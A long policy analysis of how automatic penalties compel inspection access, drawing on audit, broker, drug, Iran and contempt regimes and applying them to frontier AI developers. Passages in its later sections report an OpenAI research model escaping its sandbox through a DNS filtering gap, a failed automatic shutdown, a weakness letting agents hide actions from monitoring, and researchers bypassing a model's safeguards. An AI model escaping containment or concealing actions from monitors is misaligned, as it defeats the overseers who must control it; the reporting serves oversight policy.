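Companies whose shares trade in the United States must publish audited accounts, and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit corporation created by Congress, inspects the auditors. Its inspectors read the working papers, which record what an auditor checked, and question the staff who did the audit. Fried and Groswald Ozery (2024) note that the auditors of most listed companies must be inspected every three years. For well over a decade, China did not allow these inspections. According to PCAOB (2021), Chinese officials insisted that access required a cooperative agreement, then took positions that prevented any agreement from being completed or fully carried out.

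Congress responded in December 2020 with the *Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act*. Each year the PCAOB decides whether a foreign authority is preventing it from inspecting auditors completely. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, then lists the companies that used those auditors. A ban originally followed three consecutive years on the list, but Congress cut this to two in December 2022, as the SEC's *Staff Statement on the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act* explains. The SEC then has no choice, because the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade* provides that it "shall prohibit" trading in the company's shares, both on exchanges and over the counter.

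The PCAOB made its first finding against mainland China and Hong Kong in December 2021. It covered 15 audit firms, whose clients included 191 listed companies worth about $1.9 trillion. The SEC then identified more than 170 China-based companies, according to Linklaters' *China provides complete access to PCAOB to inspect audit firms*. Under the three-year rule, the first bans would have come in 2024.

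When China signed an agreement on 26 August 2022, the PCAOB had already published three tests of complete access. The PCAOB had to choose for itself which firms, audits and suspected violations to examine, without consulting Chinese officials. Its inspectors had to see complete working papers and keep what they needed. They also had to be able to interview anyone involved in the audits.

The PCAOB then checked whether China kept the agreement. It sent more than 30 staff to Hong Kong for nine weeks to inspect two firms, KPMG Huazhen and PricewaterhouseCoopers (PCAOB, 2022). They deliberately picked types of audit that China had previously withheld, including those of large state-owned companies. They examined eight audits, read thousands of pages and asked for documents in two batches to see whether officials would meet both deadlines. On 15 December the PCAOB withdrew its finding, which stopped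 the countdown to a trading ban for every listed company at once. In reports published the following May, it found that in seven of the eight audits the firm had not gathered enough evidence to support its work.

Access took "more than 15 years and an act of Congress", according to the *Statement on PCAOB's Determinations Regarding Public Accounting Firms* (2022). It has lasted four years so far. In October 2026 the PCAOB's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, watched inspections in Shanghai. Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) describes the trip as the first to mainland China by a head of the agency since the agreement took effect. China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026) reports that Washington is now examining the agreement more closely.

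The ban would have cut Chinese companies off from their American investors, although their government, not the companies, had refused inspection. The threat worked because the government cared about those companies. But two weeks before the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and Sinopec, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. A frontier developer could likewise respond to a sales ban by leaving the market that demands access.

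A banned company can return once it has hired an auditor that the PCAOB has inspected. If inspectors are then shut out again for one year, the company is banned for at least five years. The longer ban increases the penalty for a second refusal, but once it begins, the company would gain nothing for five years by restoring access.

### Brokers who do not answer

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that supervises American stockbrokers. It cannot issue subpoenas, as Gray Reed's *Mr. Worldwide* points out, so it depends on rules that firms and their staff accept in order to do business. Rule 8210 lets FINRA staff demand documents, written answers and testimony, and inspect and copy books and records. In *Regulatory Notice 25-11* (2025), FINRA reminded brokers that they must comply wherever in the world they are.

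The penalty for ignoring a demand is in a separate rule, FINRA's *9552. Failure to Provide Information or Keep Information Current*. It runs in stages:

- Staff may send a written notice that states what is missing, the facts behind the charge and what the broker must do.
- Twenty-one days after service of the notice, the broker is suspended, with no further decision by anyone.
- If the broker asks for a hearing before that date, the suspension waits for the result. The request has to set out every defence.
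- A suspended broker can ask for the suspension to end on the ground of full compliance.
- A broker who has not asked within three months of the original notice is automatically barred, or expelled in the case of a firm.

FINRA staff use discretion when they choose to send the notice and again when a department head decides whether to lift the suspension. In between, a broker who doesn't respond moves automatically from one stage to the next. A broker who disagrees gets a hearing, and one who complies can ask to have the suspension lifted, so the harshest penalty falls mainly on people who do nothing.

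FINRA uses the rule routinely. Silver Law Group's *FINRA Suspends Registered Individuals For Violations Of FINRA Rules* lists people suspended in December 2025 for failing to provide information. The list gives their former employers, which suggests a limit on the sanction. Suspension gives brokers who want to keep working a strong reason to reply, but it puts little pressure on someone who has already left the industry.

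Since June 2025, FINRA has delayed a firm's expulsion until the firm has had 30 days to ask the SEC for a review and, if it asks, until the review ends, according to PolicyRisk's *FINRA Pauses Broker Expulsions for SEC's Thorough Review Process*. There is good reason to wait, because expulsion can destroy a firm before a reviewer finds a mistake.

The timetable would be too slow for a training run. If a developer received a notice on the first day of a three-month run, the suspension would start in the fourth week and the bar would take effect as the run finished.

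### Drugs that become illegal to sell

American drug law has no waiting period. It is illegal to ship an adulterated drug across state lines. The term normally means a drug that is contaminated or badly made, but in 2012 Congress expanded it to include any drug made in a factory whose owner delays, denies or limits an inspection by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), or refuses to let inspectors in. The refusal alone makes the drug illegal to ship, even if it is pure. Congress extended the rule to medical devices in 2017.

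The rule depends on words such as "delay", which are open to the same arguments as "timely" access in the FRONTIER Act. The FDA's *Circumstances that Constitute Delaying, Denying, Limiting, or Refusing* (2024) gives examples rather than a fixed number of days. A factory may be in breach if it postpones an agreed date without a reasonable explanation, does not respond to the agency's attempts to contact it, or leaves an inspector in a conference room without documents or anyone responsible to talk to. It may have a good excuse if the inspector has not yet put on protective clothing for a sterile area, if records need translating into English, or if the agency asked for so many records that collecting them takes time.

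A similar list for AI developers would cover much of the stalling described earlier. For example, it could treat an unanswered request for checkpoints as a refusal, but accept a short delay while engineers set up a secure room. But the FDA's guidance is not binding, and a company could still argue in court that its explanation was reasonable.

The drug's legal status changes at once, but the FDA has to choose how to respond. It can write to the company, hold the company's products at the border or ask a court to seize them. King & Spalding's *FDA Warns Drug, Device Firms Against Delaying, Limiting Facility Inspections* describes the FDA as having "bared its teeth" over several years. The provision sets no procedure for restoring the drug's status, so a company depends on the FDA to accept that the obstruction has ended. Nobody can easily count the factories that admitted inspectors because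 of the rule, since the FDA has nothing to report when a factory lets them in.

### The snapback on Iran

In July 2015 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 2231, which endorsed a deal between Iran and six world powers. Iran limited its nuclear programme and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and the Council lifted its sanctions. The resolution let any state in the deal notify the Council of "significant non-performance". The sanctions would return 30 days later unless the Council voted to keep them lifted.

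This design reversed the effect of the veto. Normally, a permanent member of the Security Council can block new sanctions. Under Resolution 2231, it could instead block the vote to keep sanctions lifted, so Russia and China could not prevent sanctions on Iran by themselves.

Even when a penalty is automatic, parties can still dispute who has the right to trigger it. In August 2020, two years after leaving the Iran nuclear deal, the United States tried to trigger the return of UN sanctions on Iran. Most of the Security Council replied that a state outside the deal had no right to do so, and the UN did not restore the sanctions.

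France, Germany and the United Kingdom sent their own notification on 28 August 2025. They offered to extend the deadline by up to six months if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with the United States. The Council voted on 19 September on keeping the sanctions lifted, and a week later on a Russian and Chinese proposal for a delay. Both failed with four votes in favour, and the sanctions returned at the end of 27 September, New York time. The Europeans also had to act before their right to use snapback expired in October.

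Inspections had broken down before then. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites in June 2025, and Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA soon afterwards. Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on 9 September on how inspections could resume, but Iran treated that agreement as void once the sanctions returned. Iran's foreign ministry said the country still let inspectors into several undamaged sites in November 2025, including a research reactor in Tehran (Vestnik Kavkaza, *Ядерные объекты Ирана посетили инспекторы МАГАТЭ*).

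Since then access has shrunk further. A second war began on 28 February 2026. Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that inspectors visited the Bushehr power station in September but no other facility. That month the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. In November the agency reported that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026) reports that the agency does not know what became of 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for up to ten weapons if enriched further. On 15 November Kazem Gharibabadi, a deputy foreign minister, ruled out access to the bombed sites until the war had ended for good and Iran's conditions were met.

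Snapback did not cause most of this, because bombing had already closed the sites. But the threat of sanctions did not reopen them, and the return of sanctions ended the one agreement that might have done so.

### Challenge inspections, which nobody has used

Challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, look nearly as automatic as snapback. Any member state can request one at any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council, the 41-state body that supervises the treaty, vote against it within 12 hours. The inspected state must give the inspectors access inside the site's perimeter within 108 hours of their arrival in the country.

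In 29 years no state has requested a challenge inspection, although governments have repeatedly accused one another of breaking the treaty. A government that requests one makes a public accusation and must name a site, which may reveal how it learned of the site. If the inspectors find nothing, the accuser is embarrassed and the accused state may retaliate with its own request. The rules remove almost every obstacle after a request, but making the request is still a political decision.

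The European Commission's power to evaluate a model carries some of the same risk. Its first use would look like an accusation, and the longer the Commission waits, the harder that first use becomes to explain. The PCAOB avoids this problem by inspecting auditors on a schedule, so an inspection doesn't imply suspicion. Regular inspections of all frontier developers would also produce refusals that could be penalized, whereas an authority that waits for a scandal may never demand access.

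### Why China opened up and Iran did not

| Regime | Trigger | Clock | Who can stop it | How it ends | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit trading ban | PCAOB finds that a foreign authority blocks complete inspection | Two consecutive years, originally three | The PCAOB, by withdrawing its finding | Company hires an auditor that the PCAOB has inspected; five-year wait after a second ban | China admitted inspectors in 2022; no ban took effect |
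| FINRA Rule 9552 | Staff send notice of a missing answer | Suspension after 21 days; bar after three months | A hearing panel; a request for a hearing delays suspension | Full compliance and FINRA's consent | Routine suspensions |
| Drug adulteration | Factory delays, denies or limits inspection | None | The FDA, by accepting an explanation | No set procedure | FDA can treat a product as illegal without testing it |
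| Iran snapback | A state in the deal reports a serious breach | 30 days | The Security Council, if no permanent member vetoes | New Security Council resolution | Sanctions returned; access shrank |

The Chinese companies needed something that the United States could withhold. Many had raised money in New York, and losing that market would have hurt them and their owners. Brokers need permission to work, and foreign drug makers need American customers. Iran had less to lose from the return of UN sanctions, because American sanctions since 2018 had already cut it off from much of the world's oil trade and banking. After the bombing, it had a new reason to keep inspectors out. La Nouvelle Tribune reported that Gharibabadi said the IAEA probably wanted to see how well American weapons had worked. A developer that suspects an inspector's report will reach a rival may refuse for a similar reason,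 whatever the penalty.

China also knew the three tests it had to meet to avoid the ban, and the PCAOB withdrew its finding 16 weeks after the agreement. Iran had no comparable route once the sanctions had returned. Lifting them would take a new resolution, which the United States, Britain or France could veto, and nobody had published the steps Iran would have to take to get one. The Europeans could no longer offer to hold off on snapback in exchange for access, and they had little else to offer.

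China also dealt with a single decision-maker, the PCAOB, which wrote the tests, carried out the inspections and voted on the result. In Iran's case, three European governments triggered snapback, Russia and China denied that the sanctions had lawfully returned, and Israel and the United States were fighting the war that Iran wanted ended. Even complete cooperation with the IAEA would not have guaranteed Iran relief.

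Four cases are too few to show how much each of these differences mattered, and only one of the targets was under bombardment. But the comparison suggests that an automatic penalty for an AI developer would work better against a company that wants to stay in the market and knows exactly what access it must give. Within the EU, the Commission would be the sole decision-maker. In the United States, the FTC, state attorneys general and the Commerce Department could each make demands under different laws, and satisfying one would not end a dispute with another.

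### American limits on automatic fines

Each of the three American regimes begins by withdrawing a permission (to trade shares, to work as a broker or to ship a drug) rather than imposing a fine. This is partly an accident of history, but the US Constitution also makes automatic fines harder to collect.

The Seventh Amendment guarantees a jury in many civil cases. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court considered a $300,000 penalty that the SEC had imposed through an in-house process on a hedge fund manager accused of misleading investors. The Court ruled 6–3 that the SEC had to bring such a case before a jury, because the penalty was meant to punish and the charge closely resembled fraud, which juries had traditionally decided.

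The Court returned to the question on 4 June 2026 in *FCC v. AT&T*, which the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) calls a significant sequel to *Jarkesy*. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had fined AT&T about $57 million and Verizon about $47 million for failing to protect data on customers' locations. According to A&O Shearman's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC’s Power To Fine Regulated Parties Without Jury Trial* (2026), the FCC sends a notice with a provisional penalty, the company replies in writing, and the FCC then issues an order that fixes the amount. The company can appeal the order. If it does nothing, the government has to sue to recover the money, and the trial starts afresh.

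The Court upheld this procedure 8–1 because the FCC's order creates no duty to pay. The FCC cannot seize assets, charge interest or punish a company for ignoring the order, as Radio Ink's *SCOTUS Rules FCC Penalties Require Jury to Collect* (2026) explains. The Justice Department has five years to sue and may decide not to. An agency may therefore assess a penalty itself, as long as the obligation to pay arises only after a new trial before a jury, according to Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Upholds FCC's Authority to Issue Non-Final Forfeiture Orders* (2026). Justice Clarence Thomas dissented because both companies had paid in good faith, relying on orders that told them to pay.

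Congress could copy this model for AI. An agency could announce a penalty of $1 million for each day a developer kept an assessor out, and the total would grow without a new decision. But the developer would owe nothing until the Justice Department sued and won, so a company that expected a friendly administration could ignore the order. The FRONTIER Act avoids the constitutional problem by requiring a lawsuit from the start, but it causes the same delay.

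Courts have not settled whether a fine for refusing an inspection requires a jury. In *Atlas Roofing* (1977), the Court let a federal agency fine employers for unsafe workplaces without one, because the duty Congress created did not exist in older law. A duty to open a training run to inspectors is at least as new. But the Court read that precedent narrowly in *Jarkesy* and did not need to revisit the point in the telephone case. Yale Journal on Regulation's *Finding Jarkesy’s Limit* notes that the Court relied partly there on the communications law's explicit right to a jury. Omitting such a right from an AI inspection law would therefore be risky.

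Judges can impose daily fines for contempt without a jury, because a company can end them at any time by complying. Getting the original court order is the slow part. Congress could speed this up by requiring courts to hear access cases within days and limiting the questions a judge may consider.

Suspending a permission avoids much of the jury problem, since *Jarkesy* concerned monetary penalties. The government must still give fair notice and a chance to be heard. But frontier developers in the United States need no licence to train or sell a model, so Congress would first have to create a registration or a right to sell that an agency could suspend. Whether inspectors would need a warrant to enter a developer's premises is a separate constitutional question.

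### Credibility against error

An automatic penalty is more believable because fewer people have to agree to it. For the company with $50 billion in turnover, admitting inspectors costs $350 million on average and the maximum fine for refusal is $1.5 billion. Suppose one official has to open a case, another has to find a refusal, and a third has to approve the maximum fine, and each does so half the time. The company then has a 12.5% chance of being fined, which costs it about $188 million on average, so it refuses. If the finding alone triggers the same fine, the chance is 50% and the average cost is $750 million, so the company lets the inspectors in.

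If the audit law had given the SEC a choice, banks, investors and diplomats would have lobbied it intensely not to ban 191 companies worth $1.9 trillion. Congress had removed that choice, so lobbying the SEC was pointless. The pressure would have moved to the PCAOB, whose finding started the countdown to a ban. But the PCAOB had committed itself to published tests, and it would have been hard to claim that China had met them while inspectors were denied access.

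An automatic rule also limits what the authority can do. When American politicians raised the idea of removing Chinese companies from US exchanges, the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation's *Statement on Potential Delisting of Chinese Companies* identified the Act as the legal authority for doing so. The Act applies only if a foreign government has blocked inspections for two consecutive years, so it cannot be used to ban companies for some other reason if their country admits inspectors. Developers that fear a politically motivated shutdown would want the same assurance, which an official with broad discretion cannot give.

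Automatic penalties are sometimes undeserved. In the earlier example of a trigger with no review, only 27% were deserved. A discretionary system would catch some of these mistakes before they hurt anyone, while an automatic one would impose the penalty first. Under FINRA's rules, requesting a hearing delays the suspension, which protects innocent firms but also lets guilty ones stall. A developer with a large legal department would always request one. If the hearing took a month, the suspension would start more than seven weeks after the notice, when a three-month training run would be more than half finished.

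An authority could instead let the penalty start on time and hold the hearing within days. This suits penalties whose effects stop when they are lifted, but it is hard to defend for penalties with lasting effects, such as expelling a firm. Using the chips to enforce the penalty automatically would make a mistake even more harmful.

The rigidity of automatic penalties is harder to fix, because legislators have to choose the penalty before they know the facts of the case. If China had refused inspection, the SEC would have had to ban every affected company, including those with honest accounts, and American shareholders would have suffered part of the loss. Congress could have prevented this only by changing the law. An automatic ban on a widely used AI model would put the authority in a similar position unless the rule made an exception for customers who depend on the model.

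These drawbacks matter less when the refusal is obvious. If a developer does not reply to a demand, or turns an inspector away at the door, officials have almost nothing to interpret, and an automatic suspension would seldom be a mistake. If it admits inspectors but shows them half of the logs, someone has to judge whether the access was enough. FINRA's rule draws roughly this line. It automatically bars a broker who stays silent but gives a hearing to one who contests the notice. A well-advised AI developer, however, will almost never stay silent. It will answer every letter on time, supply part of what the authority asked for, and leave officials to prove that the rest is missing.

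## How quickly can a sanction be lifted, and what does it cost meanwhile?

An authority can more easily justify penalising a developer before a hearing if it can undo the penalty within days. The United States had a similar case in June 2026, when the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models and withdrew the restriction 18 days later. The department was not punishing a refusal of access, since the US government had already helped test the models' safeguards, so the case shows how a sanction can be reversed but not whether one would persuade a developer to grant access.

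### Eighteen days in June

On 2 June the White House issued an executive order setting up a voluntary scheme for developers to work with the government on releasing frontier models, including access before release. A week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defending computer systems.

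Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. It required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff, because American export law treats giving them controlled technology as an export to their home country, or a "deemed export" (Steptoe's *The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order*). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and gave no reason for the restrictions, which applied "until further notice", according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

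Because the order took effect immediately, its effects were much broader than its terms. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including the Americans whom the order did not cover. With a week's notice, it might have kept the models on for some of those Americans.

The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get around Fable 5's safeguards and make it identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every model the company tested could write the same demonstration, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5. This is Anthropic's account of the evidence against it, and the government has not published its version.

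The government lifted the sanction in two steps. On 26 June, after two weeks of daily talks, Lutnick let approved organisations use Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. He wrote that the talks had "yielded significant progress", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, but it came back first because the government knew who would be using it. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 to the public the next day.

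In return, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller model that screens requests, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding, so users were still affected after the sanction ended. Anthropic also promised the government expanded early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, staff to work alongside government evaluators, faster reports of misuse, and computing power for government research.

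These promises are weak evidence that a sanction would win access to a company that keeps evaluators out. Anthropic had already been giving the government models to test before release for nearly two years when it made them.

### The legal basis and the complaints

Lutnick relied on two provisions described in Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The department's export rules also let it tell a company that it needs a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

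Using these powers against a model was new. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had said that using software remotely, without receiving the code, was not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it had none. Mayer Brown found no precedent for applying the military-intelligence provision to every foreigner in the world.

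The government did not publish the order, and critics objected to this secrecy as much as to the law. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) called on the department to state the threat and the steps that would remove it. The secrecy also encouraged speculation that the government was targeting Anthropic, which the Department of War had designated a supply chain risk in February. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

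Anthropic was therefore negotiating without knowing what would satisfy the government. Under the audit-inspection trading ban, by contrast, China knew what it had to do, because the American inspectors had published three tests of complete access. Anthropic still got its answer in 18 days, but it had millions of customers, allied governments that wanted its product, and a flaw it could fix with new software. A developer without those advantages might wait much longer.

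Reports at the time described the harm but did not estimate it in dollars. Axios reported that the sudden loss of the models weakened the cyber defences of allies around the world. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) found developers and their customers worried about how readily the government might intervene again. That worry continues after an order is lifted, and a law firm or hospital that lost access to a model on a Friday evening has a reason to keep a second supplier.

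### What comes back after a halt

A halted training run is easier to restore than a withdrawn product. An orderly halt loses almost no work, because engineers can save a checkpoint first. After a sudden stop, a run that saves a checkpoint every three hours loses an hour and a half of work on average. If the run uses 100,000 chips at $2 an hour each, redoing that work costs $300,000.

Idle time costs far more, because the same 100,000 chips cost $4.8 million a day whether or not they are working. The table also includes the cost of delay, based on an earlier example in which releasing a model sooner was worth $10 million a day to the developer.

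| Length of halt | Idle chips | Later release | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | $14 million | $30 million | $44 million |
| 11 days | $53 million | $110 million | $163 million |
| 18 days | $86 million | $180 million | $266 million |
| 90 days | $432 million | $900 million | $1.33 billion |

The true cost could be higher or lower than in these illustrations. A developer loses much less if it can use its idle chips to serve customers or run other experiments, so an order that stops one run exerts less pressure than one that stops all large-scale training. A developer pays no rent on chips it owns, but they lose value as newer ones arrive.

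The company in the earlier examples expected admitting inspectors to cost it $350 million on average, including the risk of a fine for whatever they found. If the table's figures are right, a halt would cost more than that after 24 days, or after 73 days counting only the cost of the chips. A halt would therefore not persuade this company by itself if the company expected it to last only a week or two.

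When the authority lifts a halt, the developer can use its chips again but doesn't recover the lost time. If the nearest rival is eight weeks behind, an 18-day halt uses up about a third of the developer's lead. Customers who switched suppliers during a sales ban may have rebuilt their software around the new supplier and have little reason to switch back. If secrets leak during an inspection, a later court ruling that the demand for access was unlawful can't undo the leak. These indirect effects are why even a reversible sanction should be short.

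Some runs should not resume from a checkpoint. After one of OpenAI's research models escaped its controls in September 2026, the company decided to abandon that run and start a new one with better alignment training, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). If a halt leads inspectors to a fault in the training itself, the developer may lose everything it has spent on the run. That loss comes from the fault, so the developer should not be able to count it as a cost of the sanction.

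### OpenAI's pause

Developers have stopped their own work often enough to show that a halt is practicable. On 20 September 2026 an OpenAI research model that was supposed to have no internet connection found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates web addresses, and used it to contact an outside chatbot for help with a research question. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a summary of OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* of 18 November, gives the length of the pause as 11 days.

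At OpenAI, a monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown failed. The model kept running for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

The company has since introduced a central system called Control Room. Every research job in which a model produces output has its own identifier, and the software that runs the model requests permission from Control Room before it returns an answer. If staff or the monitoring system have stopped the job, Control Room denies the request. OpenAI's *Control Room* states that output ends within 35 seconds of the decision. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room* explains that the delay exists because the software stores each permission briefly, and that OpenAI wants to reduce the delay to zero. If Control Room breaks down, the models stop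 until it is working again.

Control Room would make an ordered halt faster, but it covers only part of a training run because it controls inference, the running of a model to produce output. Reinforcement learning needs inference, because a model has to give an answer before the software can reward it. The long first stage of training adjusts the weights on stored data without producing answers, so stopping it would probably require a separate control.

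OpenAI also operates the switch. Earlier in 2026, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in its internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). An authority that relied on Control Room would likewise have only OpenAI's word that a run had stopped.

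The September pause was OpenAI's second. In August it suspended reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks while it secured its research systems, then let workloads resume one at a time after assessing each. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold longer. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that in November Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January.

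In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI says its September pause came "at a real competitive cost" but gives no figure. The company kept releasing models afterwards, which weakens the claim that a short ordered halt would ruin a developer but also suggests that it would put only modest pressure on one. A company that pauses voluntarily also chooses when to stop and restart, whereas an ordered halt could interrupt a developer's most valuable training run of the year.

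### Contempt of court as a model

American judges have long used coercive civil contempt, a sanction that ends when the person obeys. A witness who refuses to testify can be jailed until he agrees to. Criminal contempt punishes past disobedience with a fixed sentence that later obedience does not shorten.

Twitter was held in civil contempt in 2023 over access to data. That January, prosecutors obtained a warrant for records of Donald Trump's account. Twitter missed the 27 January deadline because it first wanted to settle whether it could tell Trump about the warrant. On 7 February the judge gave the company until 5 pm to comply and set a fine of $50,000 for the first day of delay, doubling every day after that. Twitter handed over the last of the records about two days late and owed $350,000, which an appeals court upheld.

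The sum was tiny for a company that had sold for $44 billion a few months earlier, but the rate of increase made it a threat. At that rate the total would have passed $51 million on the tenth day and $52 billion on the twentieth, more than the annual turnover of the company in the earlier examples. An appeals court would have stepped in well before then, but Twitter had no reason to wait for that.

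The Supreme Court's limits on civil contempt would suit access demands. In *Shillitani v. United States* (1966), two witnesses had refused to answer a grand jury, the panel that decides whether to bring charges. The Court ruled that they could not be kept in jail after the grand jury's term ended, because they could no longer obey. Similarly, if a developer deletes the checkpoints that inspectors asked for, a sanction meant to obtain them no longer has a purpose, and the authority would have to punish the deletion as a separate offence.

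In *International Union, United Mine Workers v. Bagwell* (1994), the Court held that $52 million in fines against a union for breaking an injunction during a coal strike were criminal, so the union had a right to a jury trial. The judge had announced the fine for each breach in advance, but the union could not avoid a fine by complying after a breach. The Court also noted that the judge had in effect policed an entire code of conduct. A long access order with dozens of vague duties would invite the same objection, so an access order should be short and specific, with a fine for each day that the developer withholds a named item.

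A contempt order ends future penalties when the person obeys, but fines that have already built up usually remain payable. Under a reversal window, a developer that complies in time also gets its money back, so a company that made an honest mistake can correct it at little cost. The length of the window needs to be chosen carefully.

### How long should the window be?

Suppose the company with $50 billion in turnover pays a daily penalty of $6.85 million into a deposit account, and gets it all back if it grants access within 90 days. If it refuses for 89 days and then complies, it recovers the full $610 million it has deposited. At an interest rate of 5% a year, the delay has cost it about $3.7 million, and a three-month training run has finished without an inspector seeing it. The 90-day window therefore leaves the company little financial reason to grant access while an inspection would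 still be useful.

A very short window creates a different problem because it rewards developers for producing something quickly, even if it is incomplete. Suppose officials must decide within three days whether a developer has complied, but building a secure room and a safe connection to the checkpoints takes ten. An honest developer that does this work misses the window and loses ten days of penalties, or $68.5 million. A dishonest one uploads half of its logs on the second day in a well-labelled folder. Officials have one day to look, find nothing obviously missing, and return its money.

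The authority can avoid much of this if the penalty stops accruing on the day the developer makes a full offer of access. Inspectors would then take as long as they need to test the offer. If it turned out to be a sham, the authority would charge the penalty for every day since the original deadline and impose a heavier sanction.

The authority might reasonably refund the money if the developer complies within 14 days of the start of the sanction. A developer that missed this deadline would forfeit $96 million at once, which is a strong reason to comply in time. To keep up the pressure afterwards, the authority could return half of the money to a developer that complied within 28 days, and nothing after that. The sanction itself should still end whenever the developer complies.

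The cure period, the time a developer has to comply before a sanction begins, should depend on what the inspectors want. Ten days may be fair for a large set of documents, but it is too long for a live training run, because it is a ninth of a three-month run and the software may be overwriting old checkpoints meanwhile. The authority can order the developer to preserve checkpoints and logs from the first hour and give it longer to show them. Saving files reveals no secrets and costs little, so a developer would struggle to justify refusing.

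Lutnick's letter set no cure period. That may be right in an emergency, since somebody could exploit a dangerous flaw during a week's notice. A refusal of access is seldom so urgent, and a few days' notice would let a company limit the effects to the users or training run that the order concerns.

### Relief in stages, and proof

The return of Mythos 5 to approved organisations shows that an authority can lift part of a sanction before the dispute is over. OpenAI's staged restart in August worked the same way within a company. An authority demanding access could lift part of the sanction each time the developer provides part of that access. It might reduce the daily penalty when the developer hands over documents, and let the halted run resume when the developer lets inspectors test checkpoints.

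If a sanction is lifted in stages, the developer may stop complying once most of it is gone. Suppose a halt costs the developer $14.8 million a day, and the authority lifts nine-tenths of it in exchange for everything except one set of logs. The rest of the halt costs about $1.5 million a day. If the logs would prove a breach that carries a $1.5 billion fine, the developer can withhold them for more than two and a half years before its losses equal the fine. The authority should therefore keep most of the sanction in place until it has the most sensitive item, and partial relief should lapse after a few weeks unless the developer provides the remaining access.

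Officials also need to know that access is real before they lift a large sanction. In the example above, faking access would be worth $296 million to a developer if it allowed 20 more days of training before inspectors noticed. Random sampling gives some protection. If a developer has withheld a tenth of the files in its own index and inspectors request 30 of the listed files at random, there is a 96% chance that at least one will be missing.

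That test fails if the developer also left the files out of the index. A New York judge faced a similar problem in 2022, after fining Donald Trump $10,000 a day for failing to produce documents for the state attorney general. Trump's lawyers said they had nothing more to hand over. The judge agreed to lift the contempt order if they gave sworn statements of where they had searched and if Trump paid the $110,000 already due. A developer's engineers could likewise swear to which systems hold training records. They could be prosecuted for a false statement, which gives them a reason to be accurate even when their employer would prefer otherwise.

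### Expiry, review and compensation

A sanction that lasts "until further notice" can remain after the reason for it is gone because nobody ends it. Congress limits the jailing of witnesses who refuse to testify to 18 months, however important their evidence is. A sanction for refusing access could expire after 30 days unless the authority certifies that the demand is still lawful and unanswered. The authority would not have to prove any danger, so a developer would gain little by waiting for the sanction to expire. The expiry would mainly protect companies from an official who forgets the sanction, or who no longer wants access but dislikes the company.

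Courts are a weak check on sanctions if they act slowly. A customer of Anthropic with staff in Canada sued to overturn the June order, arguing among other things that the Commerce Department had exceeded its legal powers. Challengers have few other arguments because Congress has exempted most export-control decisions from the ordinary rules that let judges review agency decisions. The department lifted the controls in less time than most federal lawsuits take to reach a ruling.

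An access law could require a judge to hear the developer within three days and rule within ten. The judge would decide only whether the demand was lawful and specific, and whether the developer had met it. The halt could stay in force until the ruling. If the halt was a mistake, the developer would bear the cost, which is $48 million for ten days of idle chips.

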